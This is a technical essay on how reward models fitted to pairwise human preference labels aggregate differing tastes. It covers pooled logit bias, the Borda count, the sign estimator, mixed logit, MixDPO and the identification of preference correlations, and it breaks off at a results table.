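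where the right-hand side also averages over people. This is the earlier condition that the residuals times z sum to zero. For normal z, a result called Stein's lemma turns E[F(b · z) z] into the covariance matrix of z times b times E[F′(b · z)]. The covariance matrix appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

β ∝ E[w(b) · b], with w(b) = E[F′(b · z)].

The slope F′ equals p(1 − p), which is the variance of a label that favours A with probability p. The pooled fit is therefore a weighted average of individual tastes, in which each person's weight is the average variance of their labels. The weight is close to 1/4 for someone who wavers on every pair and close to zero for someone whose choices are nearly certain.

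People with the strongest tastes get little weight in the pooled fit but still contribute to the average, so Aouad and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that the fit ignores them. Suppose the features have unit variance. A person whose taste vector has length 1 gets a weight of 0.21 and so contributes a vector of length 0.21 to the average. At length 5, the weight is only 0.075, but the contribution is 0.38. As tastes grow stronger, the weight goes to zero while the contribution levels off at 1/√(2π), about 0.40. People who care a lot and people who care enormously give the same labels, so the fit cannot distinguish them.

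The paper's appendix gives an example with two features, which could be detail and chattiness. Half the annotators put a weight of 2 on detail and −1 on chattiness, and the other half put 0 on detail and 1 on chattiness, so the average weight on chattiness is zero. But the annotators who dislike chattiness also care about detail, which makes their choices more decided, so the pooled fit gives them a weight of 0.14, against 0.21 for the others. As a result, it gives chattiness 23 per cent of the weight it gives detail, and the policy becomes chattier with no average benefit.

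With lopsided tastes, even a single pair can come out the wrong way round. Let 70 per cent of people mildly favour a response, with a utility of 1 relative to the alternative, and let 30 per cent strongly oppose it, at −10. Average utility is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3. The share of labels in its favour is

0.7 × F(1) + 0.3 × F(−10) = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.512.

The response wins 51 per cent of labels, and the pooled logit gives it a small positive reward of 0.05. More data would make the lab more confident in the wrong sign. Stronger objections from the minority would not correct this, because they already vote against the response almost every time. Once the mild supporters exceed about 68 per cent of the population, the response wins most of the labels however much the others suffer.

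*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes such a case, in which a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who mostly come from high-income families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. As a result, some poorer students never learn how they could afford college, while the majority are only spared a little reading.

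### The pooled fit as a Borda count

What, then, does the pooled fit compute, if not average utility? Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that it beats the others. Assume that the lab compares all pairs equally often and that the reward can take any value for any response. Setting the gradient for response a to zero gives

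Σ F(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a preferred to b),

where both sums run over all the other responses b. The right-hand side is the Borda count of a, apart from a constant factor. The left-hand side rises with r(a), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher fitted reward.

The Borda count can also be read as an average of grades, where each person grades a response by its percentile among all the responses on offer. If a person's utilities are roughly normally distributed, the percentile curve flattens at both ends, so a response they find disastrous gets almost the same grade as one they find merely poor.

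Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the ranking matches average utility when people's deviations from the mean are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The correction and the blunt tone violate this condition, because people disagree about only one of them. They also prove that the pooled fit can get the overall ranking wrong even when a majority favours the response with the higher average utility in every pair.

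A response's percentile depends on which other responses it is compared with. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, and everyone chooses without noise. With only A and B in the data, A wins 60 per cent of labels and gets the higher reward. Adding C, which might be B with a typo, leaves A's win rate at 60 per cent. B still loses to A most of the time but always beats C, so its average win rate rises from 40 to 70 per cent and it overtakes A, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. In a training pipeline, the language model writes the responses, so the reward depends partly on how many weak copies of each answer the model produces.

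The same example shows why the Borda count gives annotators a reason to lie, a problem Siththaranjan and colleagues take from voting theory. If the 60 per cent who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40 per cent and A wins again.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the trained policy delivers. They scale each person's utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and multiply utility differences by a constant k to get the log-odds of preferring one response to another. Without a limit on how far the policy can move from the reference model, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about k and at most of order k². With such a limit, it can grow exponentially in k. If the two responses in a pair are correlated, as when one kind of answer is usually paired with another,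 distortion has no bound in terms of k.

Gölz and colleagues find that a rival method, Nash learning from human feedback, has a worst-case distortion of only about k/2 in all these settings. The method looks for a policy whose responses win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other permitted policy. These results are worst cases over all possible populations, so they don't measure how far off a typical reward model is. But they show that the choice of pairs matters as much as the formula the lab fits to them.

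### The sign estimator

No method can recover average utility from anonymous pairs for every possible population, so any repair has to assume something about tastes. Aouad and colleagues assume symmetry: a deviation of t from the average gap is as common as a deviation of −t. Their proposal is to change the loss function. Maximising the log-probability of the labels, as the pooled logit does, amounts to minimising a loss called cross-entropy. The sign estimator minimises classification loss, which just counts the labels that the reward gets wrong. With y equal to 1 when the annotator picks A and 0 otherwise, it chooses r to maximise the average of

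(2y − 1) · sign(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

Each term is +1 if the annotator picked the higher-scoring response and −1 otherwise, so the size of the score difference no longer matters.

The share of labels for A is g(m), the average of F(m + t) over people. Since F is increasing, g is too. Deviations t and −t are equally common, and F(t) + F(−t) = 1, so g(0) is one half. The share is therefore above one half when m is positive and below it when m is negative, so attenuation can shrink the majority for the better response but can't turn it into a minority.

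A reward that scores A higher gets a fraction g of the labels on that pair right, and a reward that scores B higher gets 1 − g right. The loss is therefore lowest when the reward scores the majority's choice higher on every pair, as average utility does. A reward that orders a pair differently gets an extra fraction |2g − 1| of that pair's labels wrong. So, apart from ties, a reward that minimises the loss must order the compared pairs as average utility does.

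Aouad and colleagues state the assumption for each response's utility separately, but the proof requires it for the difference between the two utilities. Jointly normal tastes satisfy both versions, so the method covers the most common form of mixed logit, the econometric model in which coefficients vary across people. The method also corrects the error in the example with detail and chattiness, where the pooled fit fails even though tastes are symmetric.

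The estimator recovers only the order of responses. If utility is linear in the features, this is enough to find the direction of the average taste vector, and the lab can make up for the missing scale by tuning λ. For more general rewards, the order is not enough, because the optimal policy depends on exp(r/λ) and therefore on the size of the gaps between rewards.

It also converges slowly. Its angular error falls in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of labels, whereas the sampling error of a logit falls in proportion to n^(−1/2). Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times for a logit. A candidate direction at a small angle α from the truth misorders a fraction of pairs proportional to α. These pairs are close to ties, with majorities also proportional to α, so the extra loss is of order α². The random error in measuring this loss is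 of order √(α/n). The extra loss and the random error are equal when α is of order n^(−1/3), and at smaller angles the random error hides the extra loss.

Econometricians know this criterion as the maximum score estimator, which Charles Manski proposed in 1975. It picks the coefficients that predict the most choices correctly, and assumes only that the unobserved part of the utility difference has a median of zero at every value of the attributes. The estimator therefore tracks the median, which equals the mean when the distribution is symmetric. Kim and Pollard derived its limiting distribution and cube-root rate of convergence in 1990, and Joel Horowitz showed in 1992 that smoothing the jump in the sign function can make it converge faster.

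Aouad and colleagues also smooth the jump, but for a computational reason. Minimising classification loss exactly is NP-hard in general, so they replace sign(u) with 2F(ku) − 1 and adjust k during training. Substituting a convex loss, the standard approach, doesn't help here because the logistic loss would bring back the pooled logit.

To test the method on a population whose average utility they knew, the researchers used 200 "digital twins", language-model personas that each represent a real American who had answered about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one response to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a taste vector to each persona's probabilities and treated the mean of the 200 vectors as the truth. With 200,000 simulated labels, the pooled fit was 63 degrees off the true direction and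 the sign estimator was 41 degrees off. The pooled fit disagreed with average utility about which response was better in 12 per cent of pairs, compared with 8 per cent for the sign estimator.

If feature differences were spread evenly in all directions, an angle of 63 degrees would put 35 per cent of pairs in the wrong order. The actual share is lower, so much of the error must lie in directions in which real responses hardly differ. It is also unclear how much of the error comes from differences in taste. When the researchers doubled the spread of tastes relative to the mean, the angle for the pooled fit rose by less than 3 degrees, which suggests that much of the original 63 degrees has another cause, such as estimating 2,880 weights from noisy labels. The case for the sign estimator is clearer at about three and a half times the original spread, where it disagreed with average utility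 on 11 per cent of pairs and the pooled fit disagreed on 18 per cent.

The 2026 conference version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human feedback, in which the method predicted preferences better than the standard fit. This is encouraging for label prediction, which the estimator optimises. But real datasets don't contain average utility, so the reward can't be checked against it.

The sign estimator also does not help with the response that 70 per cent of people mildly like and 30 per cent hate. The supporters deviate from the mean of −2.3 by +3.3 and the opponents by −7.7, which is far from symmetric. The response still wins 51 per cent of labels, so the sign estimator, like the pooled logit, ranks it first. In one respect the sign estimator does worse, because the pooled logit's reward of 0.05 at least indicates a near tie.

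### Is average utility the right target?

All of these criticisms assume that the lab wants average utility. Aouad and colleagues justify this target with a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's preferences over gambles, and society's, satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. Suppose also that society treats people alike and is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is. Then society must rank gambles by the sum of individual utilities. As Aouad and colleagues acknowledge, annotators choose between definite responses, not gambles, so the theorem does not apply directly.

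Adding up people's utilities also requires a common unit. In the logit, that unit comes from the noise, and Cramer calls such normalisations "a matter of convenience, not of conviction". Suppose two annotators care equally about citations, but one reads carefully and the other skims, so the skimmer's noise has twice the standard deviation. In a logit fitted to each, the careful reader's tastes would appear twice as strong. The 30 per cent with a utility of −10 may be people whom the response would badly hurt, or they may just as well be attentive people who always notice something they slightly dislike. Their choices would be identical in both cases, but it is clear only in the first that the lab should drop a response that 70 per cent of people prefer.

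Underweighting strong preferences can be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the Pell Grant as an example of the harm it does, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Majority rule avoids the problem of units by giving each person one vote, so the response with 70 per cent support should win. But majority rule can't justify the pooled logit, which doesn't follow majorities either. In the three-response example, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, but the pooled logit ranks B first. A lab that wants majority rule would need a separate correction. Dong and colleagues cite a result by Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) that suitably reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can make the fitted ranking consistent with pairwise majorities.

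Borda's method also has defenders, including the mathematician Donald Saari. One argument for it is that rankings carry some information about how strongly people prefer one response to another. The 40 per cent who prefer B to A also rank C between the two, which suggests that they object to A more than the majority objects to B. This argument works if the responses ranked in between are a fair sample of the possible ones, but it is much weaker if C is in the data only because the language model tends to write the same answer twice.

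## Mixed logit as the econometric remedy

Mixed logit keeps the logistic curve for each individual but lets the weights on the features differ between people. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, trace it to two papers from 1980. The analyst estimates the distribution of these weights, usually through its mean and covariance matrix. If utility is linear in the features, the mean weights give average utility directly.

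### One draw per person

The model treats an annotator's tastes b as a single draw from a population distribution f(b | θ), where θ holds the parameters to estimate. The draw stays fixed across all of that annotator's labels. Write q₁(b) for the probability that someone with tastes b makes the choice recorded in the annotator's first label, q₂(b) for the second, and so on. Given b, the labels are independent, so their probabilities multiply. Since nobody observes b, the analyst averages the product over the population:

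L = ∫ q₁(b) · q₂(b) · … · q_m(b) · f(b | θ) db.

The likelihood of the dataset is the product of these integrals over annotators. If every label got its own draw of b, each annotator would instead contribute a product of integrals:

[∫ q₁(b) f(b | θ) db] · [∫ q₂(b) f(b | θ) db] · … · [∫ q_m(b) f(b | θ) db].

Both formulas give the same probability for any single label, but not for several labels from the same annotator. Suppose every comparison is between a long response and a short one. Half the annotators have a taste of +2 for the long response, so they pick it 88 per cent of the time, and the other half have a taste of −2 and pick it 12 per cent of the time. The probability that an annotator picks the long response twice is

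(0.881² + 0.119²)/2 = 0.395.

With a new draw for each label, the probability that an annotator picks the long response twice would be 0.5², or 0.25. The intraclass correlation is (0.395 − 0.25)/0.25 = 0.58 in the first model and zero in the second. Once an annotator has picked the long response, the first model gives a 79 per cent chance that they will do so again, while the second still gives 50 per cent. The second model can't distinguish this divided population from one in which nobody cares about length, because both produce labels that split evenly.

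CRAN's *5. The random parameters (or mixed) logit model*, a guide to an R package, fits pooled and mixed logits to data on people who chose repeatedly between two hypothetical train journeys. The pooled logit gives travel time a weight of 0.74, while the mixed logit gives it a mean weight of 1.11, with a standard deviation of 0.89 across travellers. The weight on price also rises, from 0.29 to 0.39. These increases undo the attenuation described earlier. Because both weights rise, the value of time relative to money changes much less, from 2.59 to 2.82. A likelihood-ratio test rejects a single set of weights for everyone, with a statistic of 172 on six degrees of freedom.

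The assumed shape of the distribution also affects the results. A normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation implies that 11 per cent of travellers prefer the slower train. Few probably do, but every normal distribution has some mass below zero. An analyst who is sure of the coefficient's sign can use a log-normal distribution instead.

### Fitting the model

The integral has one dimension for every weight that varies and usually has no closed form. The standard approach, simulated maximum likelihood, replaces it with an average over random draws:

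1. For each annotator, draw R vectors of standard normal numbers and store them.
2. Turn each vector into a set of tastes, using the current guess at the mean and covariance.
3. For each set of tastes, multiply together the probabilities of all the annotator's recorded choices.
4. Average the R products.
5. Take the logarithm, add up over annotators, and adjust the mean and covariance to raise the total. Go back to step 2 with the same stored numbers.

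New random numbers in every round would make the total jump about for reasons unrelated to θ, so the analyst keeps the old ones.

Steps 3 and 4 are easy to swap by mistake. The Stata manual entry for *cmxtmixlogit*, a command that fits mixed logit to repeated choices, says that tastes vary across individuals. But its likelihood formula averages each choice's probability over the draws before multiplying the probabilities together, which corresponds to a model with a new draw for every label.

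The average in step 4 is unbiased, but its logarithm is not. The logarithm is concave, so an underestimate lowers it by more than an equal overestimate raises it. The simulated log-likelihood is therefore too low on average, by about C/(2R) per annotator, where C is the variance of a single product divided by its squared mean. McFadden and Train report that the bias becomes negligible in large samples if R grows faster than the square root of the number of people, though they expect moderate samples to need considerably more draws than that square root. In their application, 4,654 people choose among six vehicles, so the square root is about 68. With 50 draws, the usual formula gave a standard error of 0.43 for the weight on luggage space, while a formula that allows for simulation noise gave 0.90. With 250 draws, the standard errors were 0.48 and 0.59.

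Preference data can be much harder to simulate, because C grows quickly with the number of tastes. Suppose each taste has a standard deviation of 1 across people, and an annotator with average tastes has given enough labels to pin down each taste with a standard error of 0.2. C is then 2.6 for one taste but about 400,000 for ten, because hardly any random draw is close to the annotator on all ten. That many draws would only bring the simulation error down to the size of the average. Economists typically have many people with few choices each. The example in the Stata manual has 500 commuters with three choices each and one random weight, and the software used 594 draws.

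Quasi-random draws give more accuracy than the same number of independent draws. Independent draws leave gaps and clumps, whereas a Halton sequence, such as 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, places new points in the gaps left by earlier ones. The inverse of the normal distribution function turns these points into normal draws. McFadden and Train cite simulations in which Halton sequences gave lower mean squared errors than random draws. The Stata manual advises refitting the final model with more draws to check that the estimates hardly change relative to their standard errors.

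Hierarchical Bayes avoids the integral by sampling each annotator's tastes along with the population parameters. If tastes are normally distributed, each round starts with the algorithm proposing a small random change to each annotator's tastes, b. It accepts or rejects each change according to how well the new value fits both that annotator's labels and the current population distribution. It then draws a new population mean, centred on the average of all the b's, and a new covariance matrix based on their spread. After thousands of rounds, the analyst discards the early ones and averages the draws from the rest.

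The method also gives an estimate of each annotator's taste. NYU Stern's *Discrete Choice Modeling* course slides stress that this estimate is an expected value given what we know about the person, and that the same is true of Bayesian estimates. In the divided population above, an annotator who picks the long response twice gets an estimate of 1.93, although everyone's taste is either 2 or −2.

If tastes come in a few discrete types, the integral becomes a sum, and expectation-maximisation can fit the model by alternating between two steps. The first computes the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, given all their labels. The second fits a separate logit for each type, weighting each annotator by their probability of belonging to it, and sets the type's population share to the average of those probabilities.

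In the divided population with two labels per annotator, a fraction 0.395 pick the long response twice, the same fraction pick the short one twice, and 0.21 pick each once. If the algorithm starts with guessed tastes of +1 and −1 for the two types, someone who picked the long response twice has an 88 per cent chance of being the first type, and someone who picked each once has a 50 per cent chance. When annotators are weighted by these probabilities, the first type picks the long response 80 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a taste of 1.39. Further rounds give 1.73, 1.91 and 1.97, approaching the true value of 2. If both types start at zero, however, every annotator is equally likely to be either type, and the estimates never change.

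A lab can also test for taste differences before fitting any of these models. McFadden and Train propose adding an artificial variable to the ordinary logit and checking whether it improves the fit. With two responses, their variable reduces to (1/2 − p) · d², where d is the difference in some feature and p is the pooled probability of A. A positive coefficient means that when the responses differ a lot in that feature, choices are closer to even than the logit predicts, which is how attenuation appears in the data.

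The test has little power when each person chooses only once. In a simulation with 1,000 choices among three options, half the people had a taste of −0.5 for one attribute and the other half had a taste of 1.5. At a 5 per cent significance level, the test detected the difference 8 per cent of the time. It detected a difference 40 per cent of the time when half the people cared only about one attribute and the other half cared only about another.

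### What McFadden and Train proved

McFadden and Train showed that mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes. The theorem assumes that utility is continuous, features lie within bounded ranges, and ties have probability zero.

In outline, the proof approximates each person's utility by a polynomial in the features, with coefficients that vary from person to person. It then multiplies the polynomial by a large constant and adds the usual Gumbel noise. The larger the constant, the less often the noise changes which option has the highest utility, so each person's logit probabilities approach 1 for their favourite option and 0 for the rest. Averaging these probabilities over people gives the share who choose each option.

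McFadden and Train point out that the theorem does not specify which distribution to use or how many terms the polynomial needs, and that the data may not determine the parameters of the approximating model. Applied work often ignores the first limit by using a short list of features that enter linearly. Suppose people choose among responses of length 1, 2 and 3, and each person's utility is b times length. The middle response then gets a share of 1/(1 + e^b + e^(−b)), which is at most a third. So no distribution of b can describe a population in which most people like medium-length answers best. The model would need a term for squared length.

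The theorem also concerns choice probabilities, and a model can match these closely while getting average utility badly wrong. In the earlier example, 70 per cent of people mildly favour a response, at a utility of 1, and 30 per cent oppose it, at −10. If the opponents' utility were −20 instead, the response's share of labels would fall by less than 0.002 percentage points, but average utility would drop from −2.3 to −5.3. Linked labels would show that a minority always rejects the response, but would give little information about how much they dislike it. The fitted mean would then depend on the assumed shape of the distribution, unless the data also contained comparisons on which these people waver.

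### Correlated tastes and consistency

People's tastes for different features are often correlated. In the train data, the correlation between travellers' dislike of changing trains and their dislike of discomfort is 0.35. Mixed logit captures these correlations through the covariance matrix of tastes, which has six separate entries for three features. A final layer with 4,096 features would need 8.4 million entries, so a lab would have to restrict the matrix, for instance by assuming that a few underlying factors drive all the tastes. McFadden and Train cite simulations in which fairly simple structures of this kind captured quite complex differences between people.

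Correlation can also come from differences in how consistently people choose, which econometricians call differences in scale. If some annotators read carefully and others skim, the fitted weights will all tend to be larger in magnitude for the careful readers.

Some economists have argued that much of what looks like varied taste is varied scale. Fiebig and colleagues built a model with separate terms for the two in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* and compared it with simpler models on ten datasets. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, reply that choices can't separate the two. In its usual form, the generalised model has only one parameter for correlation, which therefore captures correlation from any source. Hess and Train illustrate this with households' responses to rebates and cheap loans for efficient appliances. The weights households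 place on the two incentives might have a correlation of 0.3 because some people like every kind of incentive, because some people choose more consistently, or because these two effects outweigh the negative correlation created by people who want rebates but refuse to borrow.

An annotator can have larger logit weights because they care more or because they choose more carefully, and average utility depends on which is true. Suppose one annotator's logit weights are 2 on accuracy and 0 on warmth, and another's are 0 and 1. If the first simply cares more, accuracy should get twice the weight of warmth. If the second cares just as much but chooses less carefully, the two features should get equal weight. Mixed logit gives a mean of 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for warmth in either case. It therefore corrects the pooled logit's misweighting only if it is acceptable to compare people's utilities in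 units of the noise in their choices.

### Annotator fixed effects

Mixed logit assumes that annotators' tastes are unrelated to the comparisons they see, a condition that *The behaviour of the maximum likelihood estimator* (2004) calls "unpalatable". The condition holds when pairs are assigned at random, but it may fail when annotators write their own prompts, since someone who enjoys chatty answers may write prompts that elicit them.

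Fixed effects avoid this assumption by giving each annotator a free parameter, with no distribution linking the parameters. But this creates the incidental-parameters problem. Each new annotator adds a new parameter, so recruiting more annotators never adds data for estimating the existing ones. For example, suppose annotators approve or reject single responses, and annotator j approves a response of quality r with probability F(a_j + r), where a_j is their generosity. Each annotator judges two responses, with qualities 0 and δ.

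People who approve both or neither tell us nothing about δ, because an infinitely large or small a_j fits them perfectly. For someone who approves exactly one, the best-fitting a_j is minus half the estimate of δ. The fitted probability of approving the better response, and of rejecting the worse one, is then F(δ_est/2). Maximum likelihood sets this equal to the share of these people who approved only the better response. But the true share is

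e^(a_j + δ) / (e^(a_j + δ) + e^(a_j)) = F(δ).

So with two choices per person, δ_est converges to 2δ, however many annotators the lab hires. With T choices per person, the estimate is too large by a factor of roughly T/(T − 1), an excess of only about half a per cent at 200 choices.

Gary Chamberlain's 1980 conditional logit fixes this by using the share above. Among people who approved exactly one response, a_j cancels, so fitting F(δ) to their choices gives a consistent estimate. F(δ) is also the Bradley-Terry formula. When a lab asks which of two responses is better, generosity doesn't affect the answer, so the correction is unnecessary.

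An annotator's habit of picking the response on the left is one kind of intercept that can survive in comparisons. Conditional logit can remove it by comparing the annotator's actual sequence of choices only with other sequences that have the same number of left-hand picks. For 200 labels with 100 left-hand picks, there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ such sequences. When there are too many sequences to enumerate, D'Haultfoeuille and Iaria (2019) use a random sample of them and show that the estimates remain consistent.

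A taste for length is a slope, because its effect depends on how much the two responses differ in length. Neither the comparison nor conditional logit removes it. To cancel it, the analyst would have to consider only choice sequences with the same value of Σ y · z, where y is 1 if the annotator picked A and z is the length difference. When the length differences are all distinct, usually only the observed sequence has that value, so there is nothing to compare it with. Even if the method worked, it would eliminate the tastes that the lab wants to average.

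The lab could instead fit a separate slope for each annotator. This is feasible with many labels per annotator and few features. With few labels, the estimated slopes are inflated, and an annotator who always picks the longer response gets an infinite slope on length.

### Random effects for paired comparisons

Statisticians who study paired comparisons have developed similar models. Cattelan reviews one by Ulf Böckenholt in which each judge's random deviations are correlated across items. This is a mixed logit in which every item is its own feature. It suits data in which every student compares the same six universities, but in reward modelling most responses appear only once, so the random tastes have to be for features that responses share.

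Even with only six universities, the exact likelihood is hard to compute. With normal noise, it requires a 15-dimensional integral for each of the 303 Viennese students, with one dimension per comparison. Cattelan instead uses a pairwise likelihood, which multiplies the joint probabilities of all 105 pairs of a student's 15 choices. This requires only two-dimensional normal probabilities. Because the pairs overlap, the standard errors need a sandwich formula like the one for clustered labels.

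In simulations with 100 judges and four items, the pairwise method was about as accurate as full maximum likelihood for a simple model. For a more complex model, its average estimates were off by up to 16 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the main fast alternative. Full maximum likelihood was more accurate than both. The pairwise method preserves information about how often the same person makes two given choices together, which is lost when each label gets its own draw.

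Cattelan estimates a correlation of 0.72 between the students' preferences for Barcelona and Milan, and −0.50 between those for Paris and St. Gallen. But another correlation matrix, with −0.69 for Paris and St. Gallen, fits the data equally well. This suggests that comparisons provide little information about correlation.

Random tastes for each annotator also leave out what annotators share. The likelihood multiplies one integral per annotator, which treats annotators as independent, but in the email example everyone who labels the pair misses the same fake clause. A model could add a random effect for each item, as some studies of animal contests do, but the likelihood would no longer split into one integral per annotator, because all the annotators on a prompt would share its effect. In 2012, Cattelan listed influence between judges, and dependence caused by their social and cultural context,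 among the problems that models of paired comparisons had yet to address.

### MixDPO and the missing annotator index

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) brings mixed logit into language-model training. It starts from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which predicts that an annotator prefers A to B with probability F(λΔ). Δ is how much the trained policy has raised the log-odds of A over B relative to the reference model, and λ is the same for every label. MixDPO instead draws λ from a log-normal or gamma distribution, which it learns along with the policy. A higher λ represents a more decisive preference.

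The experiments used two small open models and three datasets: PRISM, with over 1,500 annotators; the English part of Community Alignment, a cross-cultural dataset; and Anthropic HH, helpfulness and harmlessness labels from about 115 crowdworkers. GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained models' answers with those of a model fine-tuned on the same data without preference optimisation. The win rates, in per cent, were:

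| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The headline gain of 11.2 points comes from the top row, but a fuller set of results in the appendix gives 58.7 per cent for DPO in that setting and 64.0 for the gamma version, a gain about half as large. In the same results, learning the distribution clearly helped the gamma version, which scored 49.7 with fixed parameters and between 58.7 and 64.0 with learned ones, depending on the learning rate. The log-normal version scored 63.5 with fixed parameters and between 61.0 and 65.0 with learned ones, and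 with 425 test prompts, differences that small could easily be chance. On Anthropic HH, the gamma version loses 11 and 17 points, which fits poorly with the paper's suggestion that the method falls back to ordinary DPO when preferences are uniform.

Imai and colleagues also report larger preference margins, the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses, across annotator groups. Part of this may be a matter of scale, because averaging over λ flattens the curve, so reaching the same high probability takes a larger gap. A choice probability of 90 per cent requires a Δ of 22 under DPO with λ = 0.1, and about 29 under the gamma version at its starting values.

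The MixDPO loss has no annotator index, although Imai and colleagues describe λ as capturing each rater's sensitivity. For each comparison, the loss averages F(λΔ) over the distribution of λ and takes the logarithm, then sums over comparisons. The likelihood is therefore a product of integrals, with a new draw of λ for every label. An annotator's earlier choices don't change the predicted probability of their next one, and shuffling the annotator identifiers in PRISM would leave the loss unchanged. In effect, MixDPO is a pooled model with a differently shaped curve relating Δ to the choice probability. The learned variance of λ can't separate decisive annotators from easy prompts, because one person who finds some pairs clear and others difficult would produce the same pattern.

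Drawing λ once per annotator would correlate each annotator's labels, but only weakly. Suppose λΔ is 1 for half the annotators and 3 for the other half on every pair. The first half pick the better response 73 per cent of the time and the second half 95 per cent, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0.09, compared with 0.58 in the population divided over length. Since λ is always positive, all annotators in the model rank the responses in the same order, so the model can't represent people who disagree about which response is better.

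The change would also make the computation harder. The log-normal version uses 16 draws per update, which is probably enough for one label at a time, because the label's probability, F(λΔ), varies little between draws. The product of these probabilities over an annotator's many labels varies much more, so a version with linked labels would need more draws. It would also need training batches that keep each annotator's labels together.

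## The view that pairwise labels cannot reveal the correlation

Mixed logit can distinguish a population of annotators divided over response length from one indifferent to it only if the data show which labels came from the same annotator. Without that information, a lab sees only the share of annotators who prefer each response in a pair. More labels make these shares more precise, but they may never show which kind of population produced them.

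Data identify a quantity if an unlimited amount would determine it uniquely. Finding two populations that differ in the quantity but produce the same data shows that it is not identified. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) extends the length example to any number of features. Half the annotators have a taste vector β, the other half have −β, and each provides one label. Because F(−x) = 1 − F(x), the labels for every pair split evenly whatever β is, even if β is zero and no feature affects anyone's choices.

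### Correlated utilities in a probit

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study a probit in which each person's utilities for n responses are a single draw from a normal distribution with means μ and covariance matrix Σ. They prove that when n is three or more, infinitely many combinations of μ and Σ produce the same pairwise shares. For instance, if all the means are equal, every pair splits 50/50 whatever Σ is.

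With unequal means, the shares carry some information about Σ, but not enough to determine it. The share of people who prefer A to B is Φ(m/s), where m is the average utility gap and s is the standard deviation of individual gaps. Suppose utilities for three responses are independent with variance 1, and that average utility is 1 higher for A than for B and 1 higher for B than for C. Each s is then 1.41, so 76 per cent prefer A to B, 76 per cent prefer B to C and 92 per cent prefer A to C. Now suppose the average gaps are 1.2 and 0.8, and that s is 1.70 for A and B, 1.13 for B and C, and still 1.41 for A and C. Σ is different, but every ratio m/s is the same, so all three shares are too.

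Normally distributed tastes are symmetric, so pairwise labels reveal the order of the responses, as they do for the sign estimator. But the optimal policy also depends on the size of the gaps between responses, which the choice shares do not determine.

The problem arises because there are more unknowns than shares. Three responses have two average gaps and three standard deviations. Choosing a unit for utility removes one of these five unknowns, leaving four, but there are only three shares. With n responses, there are n − 2 more unknowns than shares.

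### Why a third option helps

A best-of-three label can distinguish the two populations above. If annotators choose among A, B and C together, 72.9 per cent pick A in the first population and 74.7 per cent in the second. Detecting this small difference reliably would take about 6,000 labels on these three responses.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that three-way choices identify both μ and Σ, up to the unit of utility. The proof uses the share of people with each complete ranking of the three responses. Best-of-three choices among only three responses don't provide this by themselves, since they give just two independent shares for four unknowns. Adding the pairwise shares solves the problem. For example, the share who rank A first, B second and C third is the share who prefer B to C minus the share who pick B as the best of three. From the rankings, the proof goes as follows:

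1. Only differences in utility matter, so each person is a point on a plane. The lines on which A ties with B, B ties with C and A ties with C cross at one point and cut the plane into six slices, one for each ranking.
2. Stretch the plane until the cloud of people is round, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. This changes the angles between the lines in a way that depends on Σ.
3. Each pairwise share gives the distance from the centre of the cloud to one line. A share of 76 per cent, for instance, means a distance of 0.71.
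4. Once these distances are fixed, the share of people on a given side of two lines depends only on the angle between the lines, so the ranking shares give the angles.
5. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so the three standard deviations are the sides of a triangle. The angles determine its shape, which gives Σ, and the distances then give the average gaps.

With more than three responses, any two triples that share a pair must have the same standard deviation for that pair. This puts all the triples on the same scale.

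The number of rankings the method needs to estimate every entry of μ and Σ to within ε grows like n²/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. The paper also proves that every method needs at least this order of rankings, because every pair of responses has to appear together about 1/ε² times. However, the guarantee is of little use for estimating the actual number of labels, because it contains a factor of 1/γ²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three responses. Three responses have six possible rankings, so γ is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸.

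The result is also hard to apply directly to reward modelling, where each item is a response to a particular prompt. With 10,000 responses, there are 50 million pairs to cover, and most contain responses to different prompts, which no annotator would compare. As with the earlier models of paired comparisons, the correlations would have to come from shared features.

### Tests on simulated choices, sushi, jokes and films

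In each test, a model received one person's ranking of four items and predicted which of two other items that person preferred. The table shows the median accuracy on simulated people. Matrix completion links all of a user's ratings.

| Means | Covariance | Logit | Probit, pairs | Probit, best of three | Matrix completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
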